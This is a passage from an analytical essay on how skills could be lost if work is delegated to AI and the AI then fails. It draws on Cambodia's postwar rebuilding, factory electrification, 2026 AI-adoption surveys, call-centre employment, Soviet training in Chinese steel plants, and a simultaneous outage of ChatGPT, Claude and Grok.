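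Cambodians disagreed with some foreign observers about how much the help mattered. One educator told Clayton flatly that Cambodians could not have rebuilt higher education themselves. Eva Mysliwiec, who wrote a book on Cambodia for Oxfam in 1988, thought most of the progress in education had come from Cambodians' own hard work, without major aid. Both could be right, because villagers could run a primary school with one literate adult, but a course in electrical engineering needed an engineer.

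Western donors replaced the Soviet bloc in the 1990s, and the number of international charities in the country rose from 23 in 1988 to 164 by the mid-1990s. Their help could be just as temporary. *Mental health services in Cambodia* reports that foreign partners trained 26 psychiatrists between 1994 and 2004. A Cambodian university then took over the programme, but training opportunities shrank once the foreign money ended. By 2012, an estimated 30 per cent of the psychiatrists no longer worked in clinical mental health care.

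Universities have grown rapidly since then without solving their shortage of teachers. Times Higher Education's *Cambodia's universities rise from the killing fields* (1999) found them still "starved of qualified lecturers" twenty years after the Khmer Rouge fell. Stanford FSI's *Rebuilding Education After Catastrophe* reports that the historian Theara Thun said much the same more recently, although the country had grown from 8 public universities in 1997 to 189 institutions of higher education in 2024. One private university awarded 280 doctorates in 2022, so the number of degrees is a poor guide to how many people can teach at that level.

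### How few teachers are enough

In Cambodia, about 25 doctors and perhaps a few hundred part-trained students, with 10 to 20 visitors, made the medical faculty self-sufficient in about three years. This is the closest Cambodia's experience comes to showing the smallest number of teachers from which a profession can regrow, but it does not establish that number. The Cambodian doctors might have managed alone, though more slowly, but they also had hospitals full of patients. When very few practitioners are left, teaching takes them away from urgent work. The speed of recovery then depends mainly on how many people each of them can train at once and how long the training takes.

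In engineering, one surviving teacher was not enough to restart the institute without help. Soviet professors filled the posts, so planners had little need to find out what Cambodians could do by themselves. The case therefore doesn't show that one teacher would always be too few.

Schoolteaching recovered fastest because many people outside the profession had its most basic skill. A clerk or shopkeeper who had never taught could still teach a child to read. Other professions could draw on outsiders this way only if those outsiders had some of the skills needed. If people had delegated reading, writing and arithmetic to AI along with their jobs, fewer of them would be able to fill in even as schoolteachers.

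In other respects, people rebuilding after a failure of AI would start from a much better position than Cambodians did. The population would be alive and probably well fed at first, and most of its books would be intact. The Khmer Rouge destroyed at least half of everything written in Khmer. Cambodians also had to rebuild during a civil war, which took money and young people away from the schools. Nobody can tell from one country how much of the delay came from the loss of teachers and how much from hunger, war and the embargo.

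Cambodia was better off in one way, because the loss was limited to one country. Vietnam and the Soviet Union still had doctors, engineers and economists they could send within months or a few years. But the schools had to rely mostly on what Cambodians already knew, and two decades later most of their teachers had still not finished secondary school.

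## Electric power and AI: how unevenly a general technology spreads

Vietnam and the Soviet Union could send teachers to Cambodia because they had kept their own skills. In a country delegating to AI, the equivalent would be sectors that adopted it late or used it lightly. There may be many of these, since even very useful inventions have usually spread slowly and unevenly. Economists call an invention a general-purpose technology if it is useful in most sectors and keeps improving, and their standard example is electric power.

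### How electricity took over the factory

For most of the nineteenth century, a factory had one main source of power, such as a steam engine or a water wheel. It turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that the shafts turned all day no matter how few machines were in use, and that a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

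Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and it was probably first used to drive factory machinery a year later. Printers and makers of textiles and clothing were among the first to buy motors, because they needed cleanliness and steady speeds. At first the motor usually just replaced the steam engine. In 1895 a visitor to the Ponemah textile mill in Connecticut found motors in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one motor was driving 1,200 looms.

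Later, engineers gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, and eventually every machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work. Materials moved through it faster, and workers could change one department without shutting down the others. But a firm had to rebuild to get most of these benefits, and David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that rebuilding seldom paid while the old plant was still serviceable. Electricity also became much cheaper only after about 1914, as large utilities replaced factories' own generators.

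Paul David had made this delay famous among economists in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which compared electric motors with computers at a time when computers seemed to be doing little for productivity. By his account, motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power for American factory machinery in 1899, just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright credit both electricity and changes in the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, and firms had more reason to keep good workers and organise them well.

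Electrification took about 46 years from the first factory motor to the 1929 figure, and most of the change came in the last thirty. That slowness seems at first to favour the critics of the argument about AI, but 46 years is roughly one working life. For some sectors to stay intact, they would have to lag well behind the rest, and within manufacturing few did. Productivity growth sped up in the 1920s in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, and the exception, transport equipment, had already done unusually well in the previous decade. Differences between broader sectors were larger, with total factor productivity rising over the decade by 76 per cent in manufacturing and only 14 per cent in farming.

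Skills can also outlast the equipment that needed them. Many people in 1929 must still have known how to run a steam-driven factory, but most of them would have retired by the 1960s. If AI spread in the same way, the most dangerous time to lose it might be a generation after most sectors had adopted it.

Some older plants kept their outdated overhead shafts until the 1960s, but electric motors turned those shafts, so a power cut would have stopped these plants along with every other plant. A firm that seems not to have adopted a new technology may still depend on it.

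### Late arrival and light use

Electricity took decades to spread, which was fairly typical. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted them 45 years after their invention on average, though newer technologies spread faster.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) separates how late a technology arrives from how much people then use it. The paper charts the use of each technology over time, relative to the size of the economy. The curves for telephones, for example, have much the same shape in every country, but some start later and some stay lower. The delay gives the adoption lag, which averages 42 years across 25 technologies. The difference in height gives the intensity of use, which in non-Western countries averages 47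 per cent of the Western level. Over two centuries the lags of rich and poor countries have converged, while their intensity of use has diverged. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization study that adds newer technologies, reports similar averages of 41 years and 53 per cent.

These studies compare countries, so they are only a loose guide to sectors. If sectors behave similarly, AI could soon reach all of them but do far more of the work in some than in others. Light use would preserve most skills, as when a nurse has AI draft one letter a week but still does the rest of the job without it.

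### How many firms and workers use AI

The Census Bureau asks American businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI in any of their business functions. In the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6 per cent said yes, up from 17.3 per cent in November 2025, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied. AI use grew faster than businesses had expected in April, when their answers pointed to about 22 per cent by the autumn, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a study by Census Bureau researchers and others.

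AI use varies widely between sectors. In early May, the national rate was 19.8 per cent, but the rate was 39.7 per cent in information, which includes software and telecommunications, and 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance. In retail it was around 14 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Larger firms also use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averages six surveys up to October and finds a rate of 40.7 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees and 21 to 24 per cent among those with fewer than 50. He warns against comparing these figures with older ones, because until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services".

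Most people who use AI at work do not use it every day. In August 2026, Gallup found that 53 per cent of American employees used it at least a few times a year, 32 per cent at least a few times a week and 16 per cent daily. A year earlier, the figures were 45, 23 and 10 per cent (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*). Daily use therefore grew by more than half in a year, while the share of employees who use AI at all grew by less than a fifth.

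Other measures of AI adoption give quite different impressions. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Ramp, a business payments company, counts the firms in its data that paid for an AI product in a given month (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). The trade publication TechInformed reports an Atlanta Fed estimate that counts workers at firms that have adopted AI.

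| What the figure counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US employees who use AI at work daily | 16% | Gallup |
| US businesses that recently used AI in any function | 24.6% | Kent Applied, from Census data |
| US businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI that month | 55.9% | Benaich |
| Firms in four countries that actively use AI | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| US workers whose firm has adopted AI | 78% | TechInformed |

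Much of the difference between these estimates comes from whom the surveys count. A firm with 10,000 employees counts the same as a firm with one in the Census figure, but it adds 10,000 workers to the estimate in the last row. Managers may also not know what AI tools their staff use. All of these figures measure use, but the argument about lost skills is about delegation, which goes further than use.

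### Use, delegation and dependence

Delegating work to AI is also different from being unable to work without it. If an accountant leaves all her accounts to AI but a colleague still does some by hand, her firm could manage without AI. A shop whose own staff have delegated nothing might still be unable to trade without AI if its card payments rely on it.

Surveys mostly measure use because it is the easiest thing to ask about. A manager can remember whether the firm used AI in the past two weeks. Researchers would need to know how often people still do each task unaided to measure delegation. Measuring dependence would require taking the AI away and timing how long staff took to restore normal work, and a manager who has never tried this can only guess at the result.

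The best evidence on delegation comes from extra questions that the Census Bureau asked firms between November 2025 and February 2026. Of the firms that used AI, 66 per cent said it only helped people with their tasks. The others said it had replaced tasks, created new ones or both. Among firms where AI had replaced tasks, 71 per cent said it had replaced only a small number of tasks.

These figures allow a rough upper limit. About 18 per cent of firms used AI at the time. If all the remaining 34 per cent of users had replaced some tasks, and 29 per cent of those had replaced more than a small number, the share of all firms that had gone that far would be

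0.18 × 0.34 × 0.29 ≈ 0.018,

or just under 2 per cent. With the same proportions, the autumn rate of 24.6 per cent would give about 2.4 per cent.

The figure could understate the risk. Only about a tenth of the businesses the bureau contacted responded, and the calculation gives a large bank the same weight as a corner shop. A new firm that has always relied on AI for bookkeeping has not replaced any of its own tasks, but nobody there has learned bookkeeping. Even so, the figure would have to be many times too low for most American firms to have delegated much of their work.

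A survey of individual workers also suggests that use is shallow. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed nearly 14,000 Americans the ten most important tasks in their occupations, and asked which ones they did and which they regularly used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) for. According to a summary by Equitable Growth, a research organisation, at least a fifth of workers used it in more than 80 per cent of occupations. But fewer than 3 per cent of tasks had a majority of workers using AI for them, and that share did not pass 70 per cent for any task.

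The survey would miss a task that AI had taken over completely, because workers would no longer list it. Workers reported almost the same mix of tasks in May 2026 as in November 2025, so this cannot have happened on a very large scale between those dates. It could still have happened in a few small occupations. For instance, only 7.6 per cent of receptionists and information clerks use AI, but an office where AI answers the telephone may have no receptionist to survey.

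### How fast delegation could spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the economy over decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet and cites David's work on factory electrification. Researchers can invent new methods quickly, but companies then have to turn these into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change their rules, training and division of work. The last two steps go only as fast as people and institutions can adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to be especially slow where errors can kill, because hospitals and regulators want evidence that a system is safe before they rely on it.

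They also distinguish access from heavy use. A 2024 survey found that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they point out that this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In a follow-up in September 2025, they stressed that "normal" did not mean unimportant or predictable.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument mainly concerns the speed of change and whether people will stay in control, and it is less reassuring about skills. They expect people to spend more and more of their working time supervising AI, and supervisors may fall out of practice at the work itself. AI could therefore remain a normal technology in their sense and still leave few people able to do the work without it.

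Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, found that people adopted generative AI at work about as quickly as the personal computer, measured from each technology's first mass-market product. Overall adoption, including use at home, was faster than for either the personal computer or the internet. By late 2024, 10 per cent of employed people used generative AI every workday. Between August 2024 and May 2026, the share of workers using it for their jobs rose from 33 to 45 per cent.

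One cause of the delay in electrification applies less to AI. A mill owner had to put up a new building to get the full benefit of electric motors, but an office can start using AI on the computers it already has. People also seem to find more uses for AI after learning the first. In Bick and colleagues' 2026 survey, people with at least six months' experience used AI for more of their tasks, and the researchers expect use to deepen as more people gain experience.

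Firms may still need years to reorganise. More than half of those that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. They resemble the Ponemah mill in 1895, which had new motors but had not changed its looms and shafts. A manufacturer who judged electricity by that mill would have underestimated what it would do by 1929, and today's low rates of delegation may be just as poor a guide to the 2050s.

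Some evidence suggests that delegation follows reorganisation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that only 2 per cent of firms had cut jobs because of AI. Cuts were more common in firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in changing their operations. Once the study controlled for these two factors, the number of tasks for which workers used AI had no significant link to job losses. These are correlations, and firms that already planned to shrink may have been keener to reorganise. But they suggest that individual workers can use AI heavily before their employers delegate whole tasks to it.

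### Competition and the remaining holdouts

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that slow adopters will last. In their account, a firm that insists on human workers and careful human oversight has higher costs and makes decisions more slowly than rivals that let AI do more, so it loses customers. Governments face similar pressure if their rivals gain wealth or military strength from AI. Holdouts might therefore disappear even if many people want to keep them.

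This depends on how large an advantage AI gives, which so far appears to be small for most firms. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three.

A gap of 1 or 2 per cent would close very few holdouts, because firms can survive much bigger disadvantages. Most of the American firms that missed out on the wartime Training Within Industry programme were still in business ten years later, although the trained firms had become much more productive.

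The executives' forecast could easily be too low, because AI has improved considerably since they made it. It is also an average, and a software or translation firm that refuses AI may already face rivals who do the same job for a fraction of the price. The Census study finds that firms that use AI more widely also perform better commercially, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect, though successful firms may just have more money to spend on it. Holdouts seem most likely to disappear first from the industries where AI is best at the work, which are also the industries that would most need them if AI failed.

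Competition is weaker in some sectors. A public hospital does not close because another one has lower costs, and a law that requires a qualified person to do a job applies to all competitors. But governments can repeal such laws, and a ministry short of money has reasons to delegate even without competition.

### Occupations that may stay intact

Manual and face-to-face work currently looks safest. Only 5.3 per cent of animal caretakers and 10.4 per cent of licensed practical and vocational nurses use generative AI at work. No one in the survey reported using it to drive trucks, assist with medical procedures, collect specimens from patients or prepare treatment areas. The survey did not cover other kinds of automation, such as driverless vehicles, which may eventually do some of this work. People will stay in practice as long as they do this work themselves every day.

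Rules and liability also limit AI use in some desk work. A common measure of how suitable jobs are for AI predicts that 61 per cent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use it, but only 16.8 per cent do. AI use is lower than predicted for prescribing treatments and for checking that documents comply with regulations, too. The researchers point to privacy rules and the consequences of errors. AI could already help with much of this work, so its use might spread quickly if the rules were relaxed.

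Regulation of a whole sector or profession is less of a barrier. In the autumn, 27.6 per cent of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, slightly more than the national average. A clinic counts as a user if it has AI write its advertisements, so nurses may still hardly use it. People who research laws and precedents, many of whom must be in the legal profession, use AI more than predicted. AI use is also higher than one might expect in some hands-on jobs. About 71 per cent of special education teachers and 49 per cent of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, probably for planning, looking things up and communicating.

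Basic skills may be at more risk than any single occupation. Among firms whose workers use generative AI, 85 per cent report that workers use it for writing or editing, a task found in almost every sector. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users say they now spend less time writing and searching for information, although most report no change in mental effort. People can write less without forgetting how. But if reading and writing skills declined across the population, no late-adopting sector could make up for the loss, and a country could not improvise schools as Cambodia did.

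Manual workers also depend on other sectors. A truck driver may never use AI, but the truck stops if nobody can send orders, pay for fuel or keep the telephone network running. One small industry can hold up many others, as happened with machine tools during the wartime shortage. Information and finance, which supply nearly every other sector, are among the heaviest users of AI. For now, firms seldom use AI for production, distribution or buying supplies, which limits the danger. But 85.4 per cent of information security analysts and 82.4 per cent of network and computer systems administrators use it in their jobs. After a failure, other sectors would need these people to restore their networks before much other work could resume.

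## Call centres and the skills kept in countries that use less AI

Even if rich countries had no one left doing a job without AI, people in other countries might still be doing the same work themselves. Call centres are a good place to look for such people. Companies in rich countries have long paid people in poorer ones to answer their customers' calls, and AI can now answer many of those calls.

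Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by a workforce data company, puts the number of call-centre workers worldwide 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year before, and the most recent fall was the steepest. The decline began in high-income countries around the time AI chatbots became common, though that could be a coincidence. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow in step with other office work. Since the launch of ChatGPT it has stalled or shrunk while other office work has kept growing, and a general slump would probably have affected both.

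The Philippines seems to be an exception. Its contact centres and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, the economist JC Punongbayan writes in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) attributes the total to the industry's own association, and it includes back-office work as well as calls. Some of the work may be moving there from richer countries. The economist Emma Harrington suggested to Fortune (2026) that AI's help with language makes it easier for companies to trade labour across borders.

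Job growth may be slowing, though. Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, reports that the industry is adding jobs more slowly, although its export revenue is still rising. The wider outsourcing industry has also lowered its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, which Punongbayan reads partly as correcting an overambitious plan.

### What call-centre workers could teach

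If American companies delegated customer service to AI and then lost the AI, Philippine staff could take over many of the calls straight away, and could also teach. They know how to calm an angry caller, work out what has gone wrong and recognise a case they should pass on. Their supervisors know how to train recruits. If 1 per cent of the 1.68 million staff became instructors and each taught four groups of ten people a year, they could train about 670,000 people annually, so a shortage of teachers would not be the main difficulty.

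Call centre agents would know much less about the work behind the calls. An agent can explain that a bank has refused a loan without knowing how to assess the application. Punongbayan would like the industry to sell more specialised services, such as financial analysis and healthcare administration, whose workers would have more to teach. He also suggests that workers supervise automated processes, but that might add less to what they could teach, because a supervisor can lose the ability to do the job unaided.

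A call centre workforce can also grow while its staff rely on AI. Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped customer support staff resolve 15 per cent more issues an hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced. Staff who have had that help since their first day may never have learned to work without it.

If clients switched to AI, the skills would not disappear at once. Suppose that call centres stopped hiring and a fraction *a* of their staff left each year. The number remaining after *t* years would be

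*W*(*t*) = 1.68 million × (1 − *a*)^*t*.

If 20 per cent left each year, about 550,000 people would still be doing the work after five years, and if 40 per cent left each year, about 130,000 would. These rates are illustrative, and mass redundancies could empty the centres much faster. Former staff would remember the work for a while, and some would keep practising parts of it. Revelio Labs finds that in middle-income countries, half of the call-centre workers who change jobs move into other customer service, sales or office work.

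Clients have a strong reason to switch to AI, because a call costs between $2 and $10 if a person answers it and pennies if an AI does, according to *Where will call center workers go*, a post on LessWrong. The post attributes the slow changeover mainly to AI that was not yet good enough, and mentions companies that dismissed their call-centre workers and soon had to rehire them. Those companies recovered easily because experienced people were still looking for work, but after ten years they would have found far fewer.

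### How far behind the low-use countries are

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product during the quarter. Microsoft starts from anonymised data on its own users, then adjusts for differences in devices, internet access and population. Our World in Data notes in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) that the estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

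Two news reports give the second-quarter figures, one from China (IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%*, 2026) and one from Thailand (InfoQuest, 2026). Microsoft calls the richer and poorer parts of the world the Global North and Global South.

| Place | Used generative AI, January–March 2026 | Used generative AI, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 64.3% |
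| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Japan | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Thailand | 12.4% | 13.4% |

The second figure for the United Arab Emirates is InfoQuest's. IT之家 gives 70.1 per cent, probably by repeating the first-quarter number.

These figures are even weaker evidence about delegation than the American surveys. Microsoft counts anyone who asks a chatbot for a single recipe as a user, and does not separate use at work from use at home. The estimates could also miss AI built into a bank's or ministry's own systems, which people may rely on without opening an AI product. Still, in a country where only one adult in eight uses AI, most people presumably do their jobs without it.

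Poorer countries may not keep their skills much longer than richer ones, even though the gap in AI use between North and South grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026. Use in the South rose from 13.1 to 16.2 per cent over the same period, which is about a year. If it keeps growing by the same proportion each year, it will reach the North's present level in less than three years. If it keeps gaining 3.1 points a year, it will take about four. If delegation followed use with a similar delay in both groups of countries, they would lose their skills at nearly the same time, and neither would be much help to the other.

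Growth could slow well before then. Microsoft's 2025 *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, and that fewer than 10 per cent of working-age people use it in some of the least developed countries. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak management and institutions as obstacles, along with poor electricity and internet connections. These problems are slow to fix, so the poorest countries may keep their skills much longer than the average suggests.

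Other obstacles are disappearing quickly. The 2025 report singled out Laos as a country where people used AI less because it worked poorly in the local language. The share of people in Laos using AI rose by 31 per cent between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. Growth was even faster in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, and Microsoft attributes much of the surge in Asia to better support for local languages. The World Bank also encourages developing countries to adopt "small AI", meaning cheap tools for particular tasks that suit local languages and needs. This would probably do a lot of good, but it would also bring AI to places that might otherwise have gone without it for decades.

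### Which skills would survive

Countries that use less AI have plenty of people who can do routine office work, such as keeping accounts and processing forms. They also have many schoolteachers, although a teacher from abroad may not speak the pupils' language. A doctor who has always worked with little equipment might be particularly good at managing without AI, but many poor countries are already short of doctors, as Cambodia still is, and could spare very few.

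Few countries can make advanced computer chips. Taiwan and South Korea make many of the most advanced ones, using machines from the Netherlands to print the circuits. In the first quarter of 2026, 31.8 per cent of working-age people used AI in Taiwan, 37.1 per cent in South Korea and 42.1 per cent in the Netherlands, all above the average for the Global North. Japan, which supplies many of the materials and machines for chip factories, was below that average. China also has a large chip industry, but Microsoft's figures for parts of the country are uncertain. National averages are weak evidence of how engineers in a particular factory work, so these skills may be safer than the figures suggest. But if engineers in these places did lose them, neither Thailand nor Laos could send replacements.

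The skills for running a power grid are much more widespread. About 89 per cent of people in the Global South have access to electricity, so some people there must know how to supply it. An operator from another country would understand how to balance supply and demand, but would need time to learn which lines and power stations mattered most. Foreign operators could help to train new ones, but would probably be less useful in the first days after a failure, when local knowledge matters most.

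### Soviet experts in Chinese steel plants

Countries that use less AI could therefore supply teachers in some fields, but the benefits would have to last after the teachers went home. China offers a test of this, because the Soviet Union helped it build heavy industry almost from scratch in the 1950s. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) follows 304 steel plants for four decades. China's situation was closer to a loss of skill than that of the European managers who toured American firms, because China had very few engineers or experienced industrial managers.

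The steel plants were copies of Soviet ones and were part of a programme called the 156 Projects. Each was supposed to get Soviet machines and Soviet experts, who would stay three years on average. The experts taught engineers mathematics, physics and chemistry as well as production methods. Supervisors learned to plan work and control quality, and technicians learned to run the new machines.

Almost all the Soviet machines and experts arrived late. Fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment on the Soviet side. Some machines were so new that the experts had to learn to use them before leaving, and their translators took longer than expected to learn Chinese. Then the two governments fell out, and in July 1960 the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped sending machines. By then, 98 steel plants had received both machines and training, 91 had received only machines,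 and 115 had received neither and kept using old Chinese equipment.

Three plants modelled on one in Volgograd show how much depended on luck. Baotou got its blast furnace and its teachers. Tangshan got a furnace, but the experts had to go home before they could visit. A fire destroyed the furnace meant for Taiyuan, and the Soviet Union never replaced it.

Giorcelli and Li found that the three groups of plants had similar staff, output and productivity before the Soviet help arrived, and had followed similar trends for the previous five years. They therefore attribute later differences to the machines and training. After seven years, plants that got only machines produced 12 per cent more steel than plants that got neither. The advantage then shrank, and after 20 years it was no longer statistically significant. Plants that also got training produced 7.9 per cent more than the machine-only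 plants after two years, 19.1 per cent more after 20 and 48.7 per cent more after 40, without using significantly more workers, coke or iron.

This is partly because the trained plants maintained their machines and checked quality while the steel was being made. The experts' sampling method cut the time needed to test the hot metal from 50 minutes to two. In the 1960s and 1970s, when China had little contact with other countries, the trained plants were also more likely to adopt better steelmaking processes and to replace their Soviet equipment as it became outdated.

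They also opened schools for technicians and trained their own engineers. This was especially valuable during the Cultural Revolution, when most advanced education in China stopped. The Chinese engineers learned at the plants where they worked, whereas the graduates Cambodia's technical institute sent to the Soviet Union had not returned to teach by 1989. Giorcelli and Li cannot separate the effect of the schools from the rest of the training, but the contrast suggests that foreign experts do the most good when they train people who will stay and teach others.

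A few experts may be enough for this. Soviet records list 5,092 technical staff in China between 1952 and 1959, and the projects employed about 5.5 million people, more than 1,000 for each expert. The Soviet figure may be unreliable, and many of those workers never met an expert.

The steel industry was also a favourable case, because the Chinese government badly wanted steel, protected these plants from much of the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution and never closed any of them. The output figures come from reports within a command economy, where managers had reasons to exaggerate, although customers could check how much steel they received. Giorcelli and Li find similar long-run benefits from training in the programme's other industries.

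The Soviet Union had itself learned from abroad not long before. Its planners borrowed American methods of scientific management in the early 1930s, and *The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development* describes how more than 5,000 North American specialists went to work in Soviet Karelia between the wars. A country can evidently go from learning an industry to teaching it in about 20 years. But the Soviet experts came from a country with working steel plants that the Chinese could copy, and a country without a chip factory has nothing comparable to offer.

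### Whether help would come

The low-use countries could supply many teachers. Microsoft's averages for the world, the North and the South imply that about four-fifths of the world's working-age population lives in the South, where 84 per cent of people did not use generative AI in the second quarter. In the North, 71 per cent did not use it. For now, a rich country that lost its AI could find most of the teachers it needed at home. It would need foreign teachers mainly if its own people had delegated much more than they do today.

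Countries that use little AI might also be in trouble by then. The Philippine outsourcing industry earned $40 billion in 2025, much of it from foreign clients. If an AI failure stopped those clients from trading, they would stop paying, and call-centre staff would have to look for other work just when they were most useful as teachers. A hospital that never uses AI may still buy its medicines from a foreign company that cannot run without it.

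Rich countries may also weaken this source of help before they need it. Punongbayan mentions a bill in the United States Congress, the Keep Call Centers in America Bill, and Federal Communications Commission proposals that would discourage companies from sending call-centre work abroad. American call centres might then keep more staff, unless companies gave the work to AI instead.

Countries that could help would probably expect something in return. The Soviet Union gave China no grants for the 156 Projects. It lent a tenth of what China had asked for and charged world market prices for the machines. A country whose industries had all stopped working might have little to pay with. Even if it could pay, the teachers might leave early. Nine of the Chinese steel plants were still in training when the Soviet experts left in July 1960, though each plant had received at least 32 of the planned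 36 months.

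## Shared AI models: outages and errors that reach every sector

A country would need many teachers from abroad only if many of its sectors lost AI at once. A bank and a hospital seldom break down on the same day for unrelated reasons, but they might if both relied on the same AI. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many systems fail together because they share a component, a supplier or a flaw.

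A problem with shared AI models could reach every sector in three ways. A supplier, or a data centre it rents, may stop working, and everyone who depends on it loses the service. Several models may keep running but make the same mistake. Or researchers may discover a flaw that makes people distrust AI models generally, including those that seem to work well.

People notice an outage immediately and can usually wait for repairs, but they may not notice an error in a shared model for months. When people lose trust in AI, the models are still available, and someone has to decide whether to keep using them.

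### Three AI services on one morning

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, although three different companies run them. Walker (2026) wrote in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. The times below are in UTC and come mainly from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

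| Service | Trouble began | Service restored | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 13:26 | 16:16 | Infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | About 13:30 | 17:05 | Outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 14:43 | 15:17, with more errors later | Routing error |

Anthropic's outage is the best documented. According to a copy of the company's status log in Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (2026), engineers identified the cause within 15 minutes but took until 16:06 to deploy a fix. The outage affected seven models, and two of them, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, were still failing at 15:25 after the others had recovered. It also disrupted Claude's website, its tools for programming and office work, and the interface that connects other companies' software to the models. A business whose product relied on that interface could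 therefore lose part of the product even if its staff never used Claude directly.

Two of the outages may have had the same cause. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" for the Memphis outage, and Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. But Xinhua points out that no public information confirms a common cause. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime that day, and Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, told ITPro that its services were running normally. These companies had been suspected early on.

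Some people suggested that users who could not reach Claude or Grok had overloaded ChatGPT. The timing fits, since ChatGPT's trouble started more than an hour after the others', but OpenAI blamed a routing error and did not mention extra demand. If they are right, a backup can fail because so many people turn to it at once.

Some users still had AI to fall back on. The AI Downside's blog post *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026) reports that Claude's smaller Sonnet model kept answering and that many sessions already under way survived. Anthropic's list of affected models does not include Sonnet, which supports the first claim. Other users tried a rival service and found it failing too. Users also complained of problems with Google's Gemini, though Google had not confirmed an outage when Walker reported the complaints. None of these accounts measures how much work people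 lost or how much they did by hand instead.

A simple calculation shows why rival services seem such a good backup. Suppose that each of three services is down 1 per cent of the time and that their failures are unrelated. All three would then be down together for

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. On 3 September they overlapped for 34 minutes, which would take about 65 years to accumulate at that rate. The 1 per cent is illustrative, and the services were only partly down. One bad morning could also be a coincidence. Still, a firm that relies on this arithmetic is assuming that its suppliers share nothing important, which it usually has no way to check.

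An analyst quoted by ITPro recommended that businesses use several models and plan how to work when AI is unavailable. Using several models would have helped less than usual on the morning their outages overlapped, according to *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026).

In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that reliance on a few AI suppliers could put the whole financial system at risk, especially if firms could not switch suppliers quickly. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most common cloud providers accounted for 73 per cent of all the cloud providers that firms named, and the three most common model providers accounted for 44 per cent of the model providers named.

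### When Italy blocked ChatGPT

Three hours without AI hardly tests people's skills, because most people can do something else until it comes back. Italy went without ChatGPT for much longer in 2023, when its data protection authority blocked it over privacy concerns from the beginning of April until late that month.

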